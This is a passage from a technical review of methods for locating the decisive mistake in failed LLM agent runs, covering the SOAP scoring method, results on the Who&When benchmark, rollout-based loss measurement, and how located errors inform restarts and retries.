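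*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses failed runs without step labels. Most steps are ordinary, even in a failed run, so SOAP finds patterns common to many steps and gives a high score *S* to a step that fits a selected set of these patterns poorly.

Scoring each step separately tends to blame the consequences, since repeated error messages look stranger than a plausible wrong choice. SOAP corrects for this by passing some of the later steps' scores back:

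$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.$$

*B*ᵢ is the average score of the steps after *i*, weighted by how strongly the language model's attention links each of them to step *i*. The constant γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose step 3 of the coding run scores 2, the failing test at step 13 scores 4, and γ is 1. If *B* is 4 for step 3 and 1 for step 13, step 3 totals 6 and step 13 totals 5, so SOAP correctly picks step 3.

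These are the shares of decisive steps that each method found in Who&When without seeing the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Hand-crafted systems | Automatically generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| OAT, as tested by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 10.1% | 16.7% |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| TrajDebug | 22.4% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole log | 27.6% | 46.8% |
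| SOAP | 34.5% | 47.6% |

SOAP's lead on the hand-crafted systems is promising but uncertain, because each test used only half of the runs, about 29. It also relies on some labels, since Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using a fifth of the labeled runs. OAT looks weak here partly because it is designed to find every step that contributed to a failure, while only one step counts as correct in this test.

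Ordinary training may already supply a usable score for each action. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) divides the probability a model gives an action after reinforcement learning by the probability it gave before. The paper proves that, for an ideally trained model, the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to the best policy's advantage. On Who&When, the paper's score was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically to find mistakes.

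### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, back to the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. This error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, it came before the step that the benchmark's experts had marked, which is a reason to be careful with the benchmark's labels.

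The experts may still be right, because they looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, and an error can enter earlier, while the agent still has time to fix it. Also, Claude, a language model, did all of the tracing, so the result is a disagreement between a model and human annotators who had slightly different instructions.

A text search, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, also showed that 26 of the 58 runs by hand-crafted systems ended when a content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Correcting an earlier step might not have saved such a run, because the filter could still have stopped it.

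Wang and colleagues also found that 72% of the 95 runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who reads the full log therefore often has enough information to find the mistake, but it is hard to notice which of many observations contradicts an assumption the agent made much earlier.

### Whether one decisive step always exists

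There may be no single step to find. Suppose the coding agent makes five small mistakes, each of which lowers its chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points, so that together they lower it from 75% to zero. Correcting one of them would help a little, but the other four would probably still get the run rejected.

Who&When defines the step that caused a failure as one whose correction would have saved the run, with the actions after it adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting even a harmless slip at step 1 would save the run, because every later mistake would be corrected too. Yeh and colleagues object that annotators can't check in practice whether a step meets this definition, and that it misses failures with several joint causes. They therefore mark every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

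Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested the question directly. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restored the exact state at many different steps, and let the agent continue from each state many times. The share of successful continuations estimates *V*ₜ, the chance of success after step *t*. The loss at that step is

$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t.$$

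In the coding example, step 3 lowers the chance of success from 75% to 5%, a loss of 70 percentage points. When the environment is predictable, this loss is the step's advantage with the sign reversed. The advantage was −1.4 rather than −0.7 because the rewards ran from −1 to +1, which doubles the scale. Over a failed run, the losses minus any gains equal the agent's initial chance of success.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The coding example is a cliff because step 3 accounts for 93% of the loss, while the version with five equal mistakes is erosion. Of the 47 real failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A second, weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion.

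The largest loss usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. It usually happened when the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the fault while reading files or searching.

Four OpenAI models then tried to name the first mistake in each run, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. At 67% of the distinct steps they chose, the chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 human-chosen steps that the researchers tested.

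The models may have done better than this suggests. They followed Traverse's instructions to find the first wrong decision, not counting simply reading a file, which isn't exactly what the researchers measured. The measurements are also noisy enough that 16 continuations before and after a step could easily miss a real loss of 10 points. In simulations, even the full procedure found the step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. If hundreds of continuations per run can't reliably identify one step, a benchmark that accepts only an exact match requires more precision than many failures allow.

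### What a located mistake is good for

The point where a run became hopeless is easier to establish than a single cause, and knowing it helps an agent decide when to start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh attempt had clearly better prospects would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had named as the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also found mistakes in successful runs, which were then thrown away. The calculation favors the first method because it assumes that no successful run would be restarted under it. But in a test, the researchers restarted 30 of the failed runs by that method, eight times each, and 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on.

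Diagnoses can also help an agent on its next attempt. Zhang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's explanation of each failure to three existing multi-agent systems, whose results improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. With Qi and colleagues' diagnoses, success rose by an average of 10.8% when agents repeated the same tasks. It also rose by 5.7% on new tasks when agents received lessons from earlier failures, which is better evidence that the diagnoses are useful beyond the tasks they came from. Agents in both studies received written advice along with the location of the error, so we can't tell how much the location contributed.

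Rahman and colleagues report that using Scout's scores to choose the best of several finished attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

None of these experiments used the located step to update the agent's policy, so they don't show that better attribution improves training. The most direct test would be to use the measured losses as credit, since they estimate the advantage that policy-gradient methods need. Measuring them takes an average of 331 continuations per failed run. Automatic tests can judge that many, but a person who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 83 hours to explain one rejection.
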